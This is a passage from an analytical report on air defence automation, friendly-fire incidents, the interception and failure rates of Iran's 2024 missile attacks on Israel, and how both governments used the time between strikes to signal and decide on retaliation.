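Hawley's history of Patriot also suggests where automation is safest. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-complete automation suited Safeguard, but that Patriot was different because it operated lower, among aircraft, where objects were much easier to confuse. By the same reasoning, automatic fire should be less dangerous with Arrow 3 or SM-3, which intercept in space, than with systems that intercept at the heights where airliners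 and friendly jets fly.

### When air defences hit the wrong target

The worst known errors all happened at lower altitudes. In one of them, in 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

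Bode and Watts describe how the software and the crew both contributed to the mistake. Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. His crew told him that the airliner was descending, as an attacking jet might, although Aegis showed it climbing. The captain of the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate without Aegis, looked at the same radar data and held his fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. The Pentagon found that Aegis had performed as designed.

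So a person made the decision, and in this case he had minutes rather than seconds. But he depended on information that the system had processed and his crew had misread. The United States had also loosened its rules of engagement the previous year, after an Iraqi jet hit the USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The new rules encouraged captains to fire before an attacker could.

The machine played a larger part in the Patriot errors of 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet didn't respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, and the crew fired. Commanders then tried to allow a second check before firing by keeping launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode.

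On 2 April that precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode, so the order allowed it to fire. The interceptor flew towards the false target and its seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead. The two errors killed three airmen and accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

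The US Air Force then barred the crews from firing without its specific permission. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, since there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Restoring human control in this way would have done serious harm if Iraq had kept firing.

The error most relevant to Iran's exchanges with its enemies occurred in January 2020. Hours after Iran attacked US forces at Al-Asad air base, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's air defences were on the highest alert for an American response, and headquarters had warned them several times that cruise missiles were coming.

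The crew was using a Tor-M1, a short-range Russian system mounted on a vehicle, and apparently lacked a full picture of the traffic over the country. It had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire. According to the Iranian commander responsible, the crew tried to ask for permission but couldn't get through. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have classified one as the other. Bode and Watts relied on press reports and statements by Iranian officials, who at first denied that a missile had hit the plane and then blamed one member of the missile crew.

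Better automation might have helped here, because a shared air picture like the one Israel has built could have shown the crew a civilian flight in a civilian corridor. It might also have helped in the case of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher was working alone, without the command vehicle and separate radar that normally support it.

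Air defences have shot down friendly aircraft in the 2026 war too. On 1 March, US time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reported the incident the next day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), but did not explain whether a person or an automatic mode was responsible.

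*Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that US Central Command confirmed the cause of a fourth loss, an F-16 brought down on 4 December by another American aircraft's "incorrect targeting". The pilot ejected. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) therefore counts four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire, but ground-based air defences shot down only three of them.

### Do rules set in advance count as control?

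Defenders of these systems can reply that people exercise control before the attack. They choose which areas to protect, when to switch on an automatic mode, and what a crew may shoot at. All three officers in the 2017 interviews said they had acted under orders already in place. On this view, an officer who has three seconds per missile is carrying out a decision that others had plenty of time to make.

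Bode and Watts answer that people must have control when the weapon fires, because those who write the rules can't see the target. The errors support their argument. In both 1988 and 2020, commanders had prepared their crews to expect an attack, which made them more likely to mistake an airliner for a threat. In 2003 the standby rule, which was meant to keep people in control, failed because an order had an effect that the officer giving it did not intend.

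How well advance rules work depends on the target. A ballistic missile on course for Tel Aviv is almost certainly an attack, so an officer has little to judge beyond which interceptor to use. Drones and cruise missiles are harder to tell from ordinary aircraft, but they take hours to arrive from Iran, which usually leaves time to check. Targets that need human judgment therefore tend to leave time for it. The exception is when a crew detects something late and close by, as the Tor crew did, and has little time to judge what it is.

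The objection that human control is nominal is weaker for defence against Iran's ballistic missiles than for air defence in general. In a large salvo, the officer may well have little control over the response to each missile. But a mistake would usually waste an interceptor or let a missile through, and neither would do any damage in Iran.

### Which errors could have escalated

A defensive system's mistake can still provoke an immediate counter-attack without anyone consulting a government. On 25 March 2003, two days after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, another Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him, attacked, and destroyed the battery, which belonged to his own side. This could happen between Israel and Iran only if their aircraft and air defences were within range of each other. They were not when Iran fired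 missiles from its own territory, but they can be when Israeli jets attack Iran.

During the April 2024 attack, American and other friendly aircraft were shooting down drones outside Israel, so hitting a third country's aircraft would have been more dangerous than in an ordinary air defence exercise. Patel had warned the year before that Israel's systems needed better coordination to avoid hitting civilian and friendly aircraft. If an American jet had crashed that night, Washington might at first have blamed Iran. The error over Kuwait happened in similar confusion, but by then the United States and Iran were already at war.

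Flight 752 shows how this kind of error can follow a limited strike. Iran kept its attack small, but its crews still had to prepare for a large American response. If the Tor crew had hit an American military aircraft, the United States could easily have taken this for a second Iranian attack, since Iran had fired at its forces only hours earlier. Careful leaders on both sides could then have faced a crisis that neither had chosen. The loss of Flight 655 did not start a wider war, so even a deadly error need not escalate. It escalates only if a government, or someone closer to the fighting who has the authority, decides to respond with force.

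A missed interception is probably the most likely route to escalation, since it harms the side that then has to choose a reply. A miss can result from a failed interceptor, a wrong prediction of where a missile will land, or the choice of a weaker layer of defence. When missiles hit Arad and Dimona in March 2026 and injured more than 100 people, Colonel L. said mistakes happen, as in any other technological system. Israel was already fighting a large war at the time. A similar hit in April 2024 would have been the danger RUSI described, but Israel's leaders would still have had days to choose a reply.

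## Were Iran's 2024 attacks limited by intention or by interception?

Interception was only one reason Iran's attacks of April and October 2024 did so little damage. In April about half of Iran's ballistic missiles failed on their own, more than the defenders shot down. In both attacks, most of the missiles that landed missed their probable targets. Iran also held back by firing mainly at air bases rather than cities, but it probably wanted to do much more damage to its targets than it did.

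### What Iran fired and what got through

| | 13–14 April 2024 | 1 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | About 170 | None |
| Cruise missiles | About 30 | None |
| Ballistic missiles | About 120 | 180 to 200 |
| Types of ballistic missile | Mostly older, liquid-fuelled models | Many newer, solid-fuelled models |
| Flight time of the slowest weapon | About eight hours | About 12 minutes |
| Main targets | Nevatim and Ramon air bases, an intelligence centre on Mount Hermon | Nevatim, Tel Nof and Hatzerim air bases, the headquarters of the Mossad spy agency |
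| Ballistic missiles that failed | About half | About 10 percent |
| Ballistic missiles that hit Israel | About 9 | 44 or 45 |
| Hits at Nevatim alone | 4 or 5 | 32 |
| Deaths | None | One |

The hit totals come from Sam Lair's comparison of the attacks in *Shallow Ramparts*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank. Lair is a missile analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The one person killed was a Palestinian man in the West Bank, who was hit by a falling missile part.

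Israel's military said that it and its partners had intercepted 99 percent of the weapons fired in April. That figure includes the drones and cruise missiles, nearly all of which fighter jets shot down before they reached Israel, and it seems to include missiles that failed on their own. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, estimated a rate for ballistic missiles alone. If half of them failed, 50 to 70 threatened Israel, and since nine or ten hit the ground, the defences stopped 80 to 87 percent. For October, they looked only at the area around Tel Aviv, where Israel had every reason to try to intercept every missile, and found that the defences stopped at most 80 to 86 percent.

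The 50 percent failure rate for April comes from anonymous US officials. Lair thinks it could well be right, given how few missiles landed. His *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*, published by Arms Control Wonk, presents better evidence for October. The United States and Iran both counted about 200 launches, while Israel counted about 180. Lair infers that the other 20 missiles failed before Israeli radars could detect them. He and his colleagues also found videos of 45 or 46 launches, four of which failed. The videos do not show each engine's full burn, so the true failure rate could be somewhat higher. Lair credits the improvement to the newer missiles. In one salvo near Tabriz, all 15 missiles were solid-fuelled and none failed.

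### Why more missiles got through in October

About 45 missiles hit Israel in October, five times as many as the nine or so that hit in April. Iran fired 200 missiles, up from 120, and about 90 percent of them worked, up from 50 percent. Leakage, the share of incoming weapons that get past the defences, rose from about 15 to 25 percent. If leakage had stayed at 15 percent, about 27 missiles would have hit in October. So roughly half of the increase came from more working missiles and half from greater leakage.

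Lair gives three reasons for the greater leakage. Israeli crews knew from intelligence that an attack was coming, but they had less time to get ready because Iran did not send drones hours ahead of the missiles. Bases across Iran coordinated their launches, so the missiles arrived close together and the crews could not reload. Iran also concentrated its fire, aiming about half of the missiles at Nevatim. In Arms Control Wonk's *A Fistful of Interceptors*, Lair estimates that the defences there stopped 65 percent of the missiles, compared with 80 percent around Tel Aviv. Interceptors that work in space made little difference, since Israel and the US Navy fired about 30 of them and destroyed at most 15 missiles.

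The lack of time to reload probably mattered because of the number of missiles. Iran also fired its ballistic missiles in a rush in April, launching more than 100 by 1:36 a.m., according to the BESA Center. But only about 60 of those kept working, compared with about 180 in October.

Israel may also have let some of the missiles through. Hannah and Cicurel (2025) write in *Forged Under Fire* that Israel had few Arrow interceptors to spare, so it moved its aircraft out of the way and let missiles land on remote air bases, because repairs would cost less than interceptors. They wrote the study for JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes US–Israeli military ties.

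Decker Eveleth, an analyst who helped count the craters at Nevatim on satellite images, doubts that Israel deliberately let through only the missiles that were going to miss. In Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *IMINT* (2024), a post on his blog, he points out that some missiles landed within metres of shelters for F-35 fighters, and Israel could not have predicted a manoeuvring missile's landing point that precisely. But Israel could still have decided to defend the whole base less heavily, and Eveleth accepts that it may have been saving interceptors. If so, Iran had learned less about beating the defences than the 32 hits at Nevatim suggest.

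### Evidence that Iran held back

Iran gave up surprise in April. Within a day of the Damascus strike, Khamenei promised revenge, and the attack came 12 days after the strike. Hannah and Cicurel report that two days before the attack, Iranian officials told Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states roughly what they planned and when, so that those states could protect their civilian air traffic. Jordan, Iraq and Turkey reportedly had up to 72 hours' notice. The United States used the days before the attack to reposition two destroyers, send more fighter squadrons and assemble a coalition.

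Iran's foreign minister said that Iran had also warned Washington directly, but the United States denied any direct contact. Breaking Defense's *Iran's strikes did little damage to Israel* suggests that this may make no practical difference, because Iran must have known that its neighbours would pass the message on.

Iran's warning seems to have given away the timing of the attack but not its size. Chatham House wrote that Iran had assured foreign governments that its strike would be fairly limited. Yet FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) says the attack surprised American and allied planners, and Hannah and Cicurel say there was still hope of a symbolic strike with a handful of weapons.

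Iran's choice of targets is stronger evidence of restraint. All three sites it named in April were military and away from large towns. The Iran Primer reports that the Revolutionary Guards' commander, Hossein Salami, said afterwards that the attack "could have been very extensive". He had an obvious reason to say this after hitting so little, but Iran's later behaviour supports him. Rubin's *The Israel–Iran War* contrasts the 2024 strikes on military installations with the bombardment of Israeli cities in June 2025. Iran could have fired at cities in 2024 as well.

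Iran was less careful in October. That attack also seemed to mostly avoid civilian areas, according to OPB's *How Iran's missile strike on Israel appears to have hit some targets* (2024). But Iran fired inaccurate missiles at the Mossad's headquarters in northern Tel Aviv, which meant accepting that some would land on homes. Fetter and Wright list one hit near a shopping centre five kilometres from the headquarters and another in a town 7.5 kilometres away, where the blast reportedly damaged 100 homes. Israelis filed about 2,500 damage claims, worth about $50 million.

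Two other common arguments that Iran held back are weaker than they seem. The first is that Iran kept Hezbollah's large missile arsenal out of the April attack, although Hezbollah fired rockets at the Golan Heights that night. RUSI thinks Iran wanted to preserve Hezbollah as an important ally and as its main deterrent against Israel. That is a reason for Iran to avoid a wider war, but not to want its own missiles to miss. The second is that Iran's mission to the United Nations called the matter concluded, provided that Israel did not respond. But Iran would have had even more reason to say this if it expected the attack to have done serious damage.

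Analysts also disagree about why Iran used slow drones. Dina Esfandiary of the International Crisis Group told Breaking Defense that Iran deliberately chose slow weapons to give everyone time to shoot them down. But Iran had to launch the drones first if it wanted all its weapons to arrive together.

### Evidence that Iran wanted to do damage

In a paper for the BESA Center, Uzi Rubin, who founded Israel's Arrow programme, estimated that Iran had to stagger its launches over about eight hours for all its weapons to reach Nevatim together. It had to coordinate slower drones, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and jet-powered drones, the last of which probably took off from western Iraq an hour before impact. Rubin considers this at least as complex as Russia's opening strike on Ukraine in 2022. Carter and Kagan recognized the method from later Russian attacks, in which drones and cruise missiles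 distract the defences while ballistic missiles get through. Iran would not have needed such careful timing for a show of force. The plan failed partly because aircraft destroyed the drones and cruise missiles far from Israel, before they could distract the crews dealing with ballistic missiles.

Iran had also practised hitting Nevatim. In February 2024 its state television showed the Revolutionary Guards destroying a mock-up of the base's F-35 hangars with ballistic missiles, according to ABC News' *As Iran threatens Israel, the danger of Tehran's long-vaunted missile program remains*. Israel's military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said Iran had expected to "paralyze the base", the United States Institute of Peace reported. The White House took a similar view, but both it and Hagari had an interest in making the defence look as successful as possible.

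Outside experts disagreed, even within the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Fabian Hinz told the Associated Press that the attack was "very clearly not something symbolic", while his colleague Hasan Alhasan told Breaking Defense that Iran probably meant to minimize the damage by signalling its intentions in advance.

The October attack helps answer this question. In April, Chatham House argued that if Iran had wanted to cause Israel serious pain, it would have used more fast, precise ballistic missiles and left Israel little time to prepare. The April attack did include many ballistic missiles, and Carter and Kagan note that Russia had never fired close to 120 large ones in a single strike. But in October, Iran did almost exactly what Chatham House had described.

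Iran's October attack doesn't prove what it wanted in April, because Israel had by then killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed much of the group's arsenal, so Iran had more to avenge. But Iran attacked Nevatim again and changed the parts of its plan that had failed, which is easier to explain if the April result had disappointed its commanders. Khamenei said after the April attack that the number of hits was "of secondary importance", but he would have had good reason to say that if the attack had failed.

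### How many missiles could have landed in April

The range of 12 to about 100 hits that follows from Carter and Kagan's interception rates assumes that all 120 missiles work. Allowing for failures,

hits = missiles fired × share that work × (1 − interception rate).

The table applies this to the 120 missiles of April.

| Interception rate | Hits if all work | Hits if 90 percent work, as in October | Hits if 50 percent work, as in April |
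|---|---|---|---|
| 16 percent, as in Ukraine | 101 | 91 | 50 |
| 50 percent | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| 85 percent, roughly Israel's actual rate | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 12 | 11 | 6 |

About 60 of the 120 missiles failed, the defenders shot down about 51, and nine landed. If Israel had defended itself only as well as Ukraine, about 50 would have landed.

About 45 missiles landed in the October attack, which roughly indicates what 50 hits would have done. US national security adviser Jake Sullivan called that attack "defeated and ineffective" on the day. Jeffrey Lewis, who led the analysis of the satellite images, told Michigan Public (2024) that the craters "complicate" that account. But the 32 or more missiles that hit Nevatim did little military damage. They hit a hangar for refuelling aircraft, a few other buildings and some taxiways, most of which Israel repaired within a day or two. Israel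 said it lost no aircraft. One F-35 shelter seems to have withstood a direct hit, and Eveleth attributes the light damage as much to luck as to inaccuracy.

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its *circular error probable* (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of the missiles land. Iran has advertised a CEP of 50 metres for the Emad, the main missile of the April attack. Eveleth calculated a CEP of 908 metres from the October craters in *Nevatim Strike* (Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, 2024), and he thinks the true figure is probably 800 to 900. He had to guess the missiles' aim points, which nobody outside Iran knows exactly, but even the assumptions most favourable to Iran gave about 500 metres. Lair and his colleagues had earlier estimated about 1,200 metres for April, but from only four hits.

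The chance that one missile destroys its target is

1 − 0.5^((*R* ÷ CEP)²),

where *R* is how close it has to land. A hardened aircraft shelter is about 20 metres across and needs a direct hit, so *R* is 10 metres. With a CEP of 908 metres, each missile has a 0.008 percent chance of hitting a particular shelter. Even if Iran fired 50 working missiles at that shelter and Israel intercepted none, the chance of a hit would be only about 0.4 percent. If the advertised 50 metres were right, each missile would have a 2.7 percent chance, more than 300 times higher.

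So Iran would probably not have crippled Nevatim in April even against much weaker defences. The greater danger was to people living near a target. By the same formula, one missile in 16, or about three in 50, would land about 1.8 kilometres (twice the CEP) or more from its target. Around Nevatim those missiles would probably hit open ground, but in Tel Aviv they would hit other neighbourhoods. Some could land even farther away, because missiles overshoot or undershoot more often than they drift sideways, which makes the real pattern a long ellipse rather than a circle.

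Fetter and Wright conclude that interception reduced the damage in 2024, but that the damage was low mainly for other reasons. The missiles were inaccurate and carried conventional warheads, which destroy concrete buildings only within 10 to 20 metres. People had time to take shelter, and Iran did not concentrate its fire on crowded areas.

None of this includes the drones. Rubin says Ukraine shoots down about 80 percent of Shaheds. At that rate, about 34 of the 170 drones launched in April would have got through. Their warheads weigh only about 45 kilograms, compared with up to 750 for the ballistic missiles. But almost all the drones Iran launched at Saudi oil facilities in 2019 hit their targets. Against aircraft parked in the open, 34 drones might have done more damage than 50 inaccurate missiles.

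### Could Iran have planned for moderate damage?

Carter and Kagan argue that Iran wanted to do real damage without provoking a massive Israeli response. This fits the evidence better than describing the attack as either symbolic or unrestrained. Iran chose remote military targets and warned its neighbours, yet it designed the attack to overwhelm Israel's defences. Rubin estimates, from Iranian statements after the attack, that Iran expected about half of its weapons to get through.

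Such a plan is risky because it depends on a forecast of how many missiles Israel will stop. If Iran expected half of its 120 missiles to fail and Israel to intercept half of the rest, it would have expected 30 hits. It got nine because Israel stopped about 85 percent of the missiles that did not fail, and it would have got 50 if Israel had done no better than Ukraine. Small forecasting errors matter most when the defences are good. If Iran plans for an interception rate of 90 percent and the defenders manage only 80, twice as many missiles land as planned.

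Israel's interception rate was especially hard for Iran to predict because it depended partly on other governments. According to Hannah and Cicurel, Saudi Arabia agreed to join the coalition only just before the attack. They also think Israel would not have had time to stop every drone and cruise missile if all 200 had crossed its borders at about the same time as the ballistic missiles. Iran's own threats and warnings helped to raise the interception rate by giving the United States time to build the coalition.

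Iran may also have misjudged its own missiles. Six of the 15 missiles it fired one night in January 2020 precisely hit important buildings at Al-Asad air base in Iraq, although most of the 15 failed or missed. Those missiles were different models and flew only 500 to 700 kilometres. Eveleth suggested, in reply to a reader, that the missiles fired at Israel may have done worse because they lost their satellite navigation signal. If Iran's commanders expected the accuracy of 2020, they could reasonably have thought that 30 hits would wreck much of Nevatim and kill few civilians, which would have been the moderate damage Carter and Kagan have in mind.

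Iran could hardly choose to inflict moderate damage with the missiles it had. Eveleth argues that they are so inaccurate that they can credibly threaten only cities. Firing them at air bases achieves little, while firing them at cities risks the massive response Iran wants to avoid.

Iran's errors in April probably all reduced the damage. In October it compensated by firing more and better missiles, some at targets in northern Tel Aviv, and about five times as many landed as in April. They killed no Israelis, but that depended on exactly where each missile fell and whether people had reached their shelters, neither of which Iran controlled.

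## How leaders used the time between blows

In 2024 Iran and Israel took days or weeks to answer each other's attacks, although missiles could arrive in about 12 minutes. Leaders spent the time preparing strikes, arguing with colleagues and allies, and sending messages to the enemy. The delays helped Israel settle on smaller replies than some of its leaders wanted. But Israel also had plenty of time before it bombed Damascus and still badly misjudged how Iran would respond.

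| Interval in 2024 | Who had to decide | Days | 12-minute missile flights that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus strike to Iran's attack, 1–13 April | Iran | 12 | 1,440 |
| Iran's attack to Israel's reply, 14–19 April | Israel | 5 | 600 |
| Killing of Hezbollah's leader to Iran's attack, 27 September–1 October | Iran | 4 | 480 |
| Iran's attack to Israel's reply, 1–26 October | Israel | 25 | 3,000 |

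In these exchanges, an air defence officer had seconds to deal with an incoming missile, but the cabinet did not have to decide anything that night, even if the missile got through.

Leaders spent some of this time preparing attacks rather than deliberating. Iran had to take missiles out of storage and put them on launchers, and Israel wanted American authorization to fly over other countries. Iran also waited two months to attack after Israel killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran on 31 July, according to The Iran Primer. By then Israel had also killed Hezbollah's leader.

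### How Israel misjudged the Damascus strike

Israel began planning the strike two months ahead. The target was General Mohammad Reza Zahedi, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' Quds Force in Syria and Lebanon. *Inside Israel's High-Stakes Fight From October 7 To The Heart Of Tehran*, an excerpt from Bob and Kaufman's book on Israel's war leadership, describes a planning meeting on 20 March where slides showed that the building to be hit was close to the Iranian and Canadian embassies.

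Israeli military intelligence and the Mossad made almost identical forecasts of Iran's response to the strike. They gave a medium-to-high probability to a proportionate response, such as a few rockets or drones from Syria, and a medium-to-low probability to Iran launching drones directly, which they thought Israel could handle. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu approved the strike on 22 March, ten days before it happened. The Irish Times (2024), carrying a New York Times report based partly on internal Israeli defence records, found that none of the assessments predicted a response as fierce as Iran's. Even after the strike, the Mossad's director, David Barnea, thought the worst case was probably an attack on an Israeli embassy somewhere.

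The forecasters relied on Iran's past behavior. Israel had killed another senior Guards commander near Damascus in December 2023, and Iran had not attacked Israel from Iranian soil. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at Tel Aviv University, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Strike, counterstrike* that Israel had for years expected direct retaliation only if it attacked Iran's nuclear facilities.

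The building made this case different. Herzi Halevi, then Israel's military chief, insists that it was neither an embassy nor a consulate and that Damascus land records did not list it as diplomatic property. He believes that Iranian officials misled Khamenei about this and that Khamenei might otherwise have responded differently. Halevi had recommended the strike, so he has a reason to blame someone else. But even if he is right about the land records, Iranian diplomats had used the building, and Israel failed to predict that both Tehran and Washington would regard it as diplomatic.

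In RAND's terms, this was inadvertent escalation, because Israel meant to kill Zahedi but did not realize it was crossing an Iranian line. More time would probably not have helped. For three weeks before the strike, Israeli officers tried and failed to find out which floor and room Zahedi would be in. They focused on the details of the attack and largely did not challenge the assumption about Iran's response.

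### Twelve days of messages

Iran used the next 12 days to build a case for retaliation and limit the consequences. On the night of the strike, its foreign ministry summoned the Swiss ambassador, who represents American interests in Tehran, to say that it held the United States responsible. Iranian media reported the next day that the Supreme National Security Council would meet to discuss a response, according to AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Iran also sought a UN Security Council condemnation but failed to get one.

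The United States replied through Oman, Turkey and Switzerland that it had played no part in the strike and did not want war. It had learned of the strike only minutes beforehand. On 7 April Iran's foreign minister told his Omani counterpart that Iran had to strike back but would keep its attack contained. Iran kept a line to Oman open throughout the attack so it could exchange messages with Washington.

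The messages left the size of the attack unclear. Bergman and Kingsley report in *Israel Planned Bigger Attack on Iran, but Scaled it Back* (New York Times, April 2024) that Israeli intelligence first expected a swarm of drones and up to ten ballistic missiles, then raised its estimate to 60 missiles. Iran fired more than 100. Washington thought American and Israeli defences could handle 50, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

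Israeli officials say Iran expanded its plans while promising restraint. Iran may have been deceiving them, or it may have considered 300 weapons aimed at military sites a contained response. Either way, Iran and Israel understood "contained" differently, and 12 days of messages did not resolve the difference.

US officials also prepared to restrain Israel. General Erik Kurilla, the top US commander in the Middle East, flew to Israel on 11 April and wanted to stay through the attack. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered him to leave, because his presence might make the United States look complicit in whatever Israel did next.

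### The counterstrike Israel nearly launched

During the same days, Israel prepared a counterstrike that would have removed most of the delay between Iran's attack and its own response. Bergman and Kingsley report that its leaders discussed a plan to bomb military targets across Iran, including near Tehran, as soon as Iran began launching drones and before Israel knew whether the attack had done any damage. Halevi and the air force chief, Tomer Bar, presented the plan to the war cabinet on 12 April.

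This was probably the closest either side came in 2024 to automatic retaliation. The cabinet still had to give the order, but it would have been responding to a forecast while the drones were still in the air, and the interval would have shrunk from five days to a few hours. Planning ahead can speed up a war this way even without autonomous weapons.

Israel's leaders came close to ordering the strikes that night, Israeli officials told the New York Times, but several things held them back. The defences stopped most of the weapons, which made a quick response less urgent. Some officials also worried that launching strikes during the attack would divert attention from defence. Then, at about four in the morning in Israel, Netanyahu spoke to President Joe Biden.

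Biden told Netanyahu in a call, "You got a win. Take the win," according to Axios' *Biden told Bibi U.S. won't support an Israeli counterattack on Iran* (2024). Biden said the United States would neither join nor support an attack on Iran. The Jerusalem Post quotes a blunter warning, that if Israel launched a big attack, "you're on your own." After the call, Netanyahu opposed immediate retaliation, according to the Israeli officials who spoke to Bergman and Kingsley.

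Accounts conflict over which ministers wanted restraint. The Israeli broadcaster Kan reported that most of the war cabinet, including the former generals Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot, had favoured an immediate attack. Netanyahu's office quickly disputed this, according to The Jewish Press (2024). Three days later, Axios' *Israel considered striking Iran on Monday but decided to wait, officials say* (2024) also listed Gantz and Eisenkot among those pushing for a response, and described Netanyahu as more cautious. In a later account by The Jerusalem Post, Gantz and Eisenkot were the most concerned to keep the response limited, while Netanyahu was more willing to take risks. Ministers may have changed their minds during the week, and all had reasons to give reporters a flattering version.

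The accounts agree that Israel debated an immediate strike and put it off. The war cabinet considered a strike again on Monday 15 April and postponed it again. Officials told Axios the reasons were "operational", while Bergman and Kingsley's sources said Israel feared heavier attacks by Hezbollah. In a Hebrew University poll that week, which iSideWith reposted from a newspaper report, 52 percent of Israelis opposed any response.

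### A reply that Iran could ignore

By 19 April Israel had replaced its broad plan with a strike on one air defence site. Aircraft fired a few missiles from several hundred miles west of Iran, while small drones distracted the air defences. Satellite images later showed damage to a radar from a Russian-made S-300 system at an air base in Isfahan province, according to USIP's *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran*.

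One missile hit the site and another exploded in the air. An Israeli official told Bergman and Kingsley that the air force had destroyed the second missile on purpose once the first had hit, to avoid too much damage. A Western official thought it might have malfunctioned. If the Israeli official is right, people were still adjusting the size of the strike after launching it.

Israel was signalling, which means telling an opponent what you intend and where you will stop, through warnings, choice of target or public statements. The site it struck helped protect nuclear facilities, so by hitting it Israel hinted that it could have hit those too. Israel had also sent Iran a private message. According to The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* (2025), a review of Bob Woodward's book *War*, the message said that Israel would respond "but we consider our response to be the end".

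Iranian officials played down the strike on Isfahan and mostly avoided blaming Israel. The Soufan Center's *Iran's Gains and Setbacks from Attack on Israel* (2024) notes that Tehran said it would not respond. An American official had predicted to Axios that even a small Israeli strike would probably bring Iranian retaliation. That prediction overestimated Iran's response, after officials had underestimated its response to the earlier strike in Damascus.

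### Choosing targets in October

Netanyahu promised that Iran would pay for its second attack, and his government spent more than three weeks deciding how, without another race to retaliate that night. Israel considered striking nuclear and oil facilities until mid-October, when the Biden administration obtained assurances that Israel would spare them, according to ABC News' *Israel attacks Iran in series of pre-dawn airstrikes targeting military infrastructure*.

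According to the Jerusalem Post, Halevi and Defense Minister Yoav Gallant wanted a forceful strike but were willing to leave the nuclear programme alone to keep American support. In the paper's account, Netanyahu had become more prepared to defy Biden, with a US election a month away and Donald Trump ahead in the polls, but he also wanted American help in stopping any further Iranian missiles.

On 26 October Israeli aircraft hit Iran's four remaining S-300 systems and more than a dozen other air defence and missile production sites. The Post also lists one nuclear-related target at the Parchin military complex, so Israel did not spare the nuclear programme completely. According to the Post, Iran's missile production fell from 14 a week to one.

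Before attacking, Israel told Iran roughly what it would and would not hit, according to Axios' *Israel sent message to Iran ahead of attack and warned against response* (2024). The message went through several intermediaries, including the Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp. Israel also threatened a larger attack if Iran retaliated, especially if the retaliation killed or injured Israeli civilians. The United States later told Iran that it could not hold Israel back a second time, The Times of Israel reported.

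Iran's armed forces called the damage limited, although the strikes had killed four air defence personnel. Khamenei said it would be wrong either to exaggerate the attack or "to say that it was nothing", according to Dawn's *Israel’s gradual escalation against Iran* (2024). That left him free to retaliate later. American officials again wrongly expected a limited Iranian response within days.

These private messages worked better than the ones before Iran's April attack, perhaps because Israel said what it would hit. Iran could check that against the strike as soon as it was over, which it could not have done with a general promise of restraint.

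### Did missile defence make restraint easier?

Israeli officials cite the lack of damage as one reason for dropping the April counterstrike. This is direct evidence that the interceptions helped persuade Israel to hold back, although it comes from anonymous officials explaining a decision that had turned out well. It is harder to tell how much the interceptions mattered compared with Biden's pressure and the fear of Hezbollah.

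*Deterrence Through Response Curves* (Berman, Khadka and colleagues, 2024) models escalation using each side's *response curve*, which gives the damage that side inflicts for each level of damage it has just suffered. Suppose that Israel inflicts *a* times the damage it suffers, and Iran *b* times. Each full round then multiplies the damage by *a* × *b*, so the exchange dies down if this product is below one and escalates if it is above one.

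Missile defence is easy to add. If Israel intercepts a share *i* of the damage Iran attempts, the factor becomes

*a* × *b* × (1 − *i*).

If each side hits back 1.5 times as hard as it was hit, *a* and *b* are both 1.5, and without defences the violence grows by a factor of 2.25 each round. If Israel stops 85 percent of incoming fire, the factor drops to 0.34 and the exchange soon fades. With these made-up numbers, the exchange fades at any interception rate above about 56 percent.

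But this assumes that Israel responds to the harm it has suffered. If it responds to what Iran tried to do, interception makes no difference and the factor stays at 2.25. Israel's leaders had to choose between these responses in April. They grew more eager for a strong counterattack when the forecast rose to 60 missiles, before Iran had fired any. After the attack, Israeli officials stressed its scale, while Biden stressed how little it had achieved. Israel's small reply suggests that the outcome mattered more to its leaders, at least once Biden had argued that it should.

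Research on Gaza is of only limited help. Berman and colleagues used United Nations security reports from 2007 to 2017 to identify 1,168 episodes of violence between Israel and Gazan militants. More than half lasted less than five hours, and attacks tended to fall back to a low but persistent level. Introducing Iron Dome did not change how the militants responded to Israeli attacks, which surprised the researchers.

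That result concerns the people firing the rockets and provides little evidence about Israeli restraint, which the study would have had trouble detecting. Berman and colleagues measured each attack by the casualties that weapons of its type usually cause, so a rocket that Iron Dome destroyed counted the same as one that landed. They also left out Israel's three major operations in Gaza, where a decision to hold back would have mattered most.

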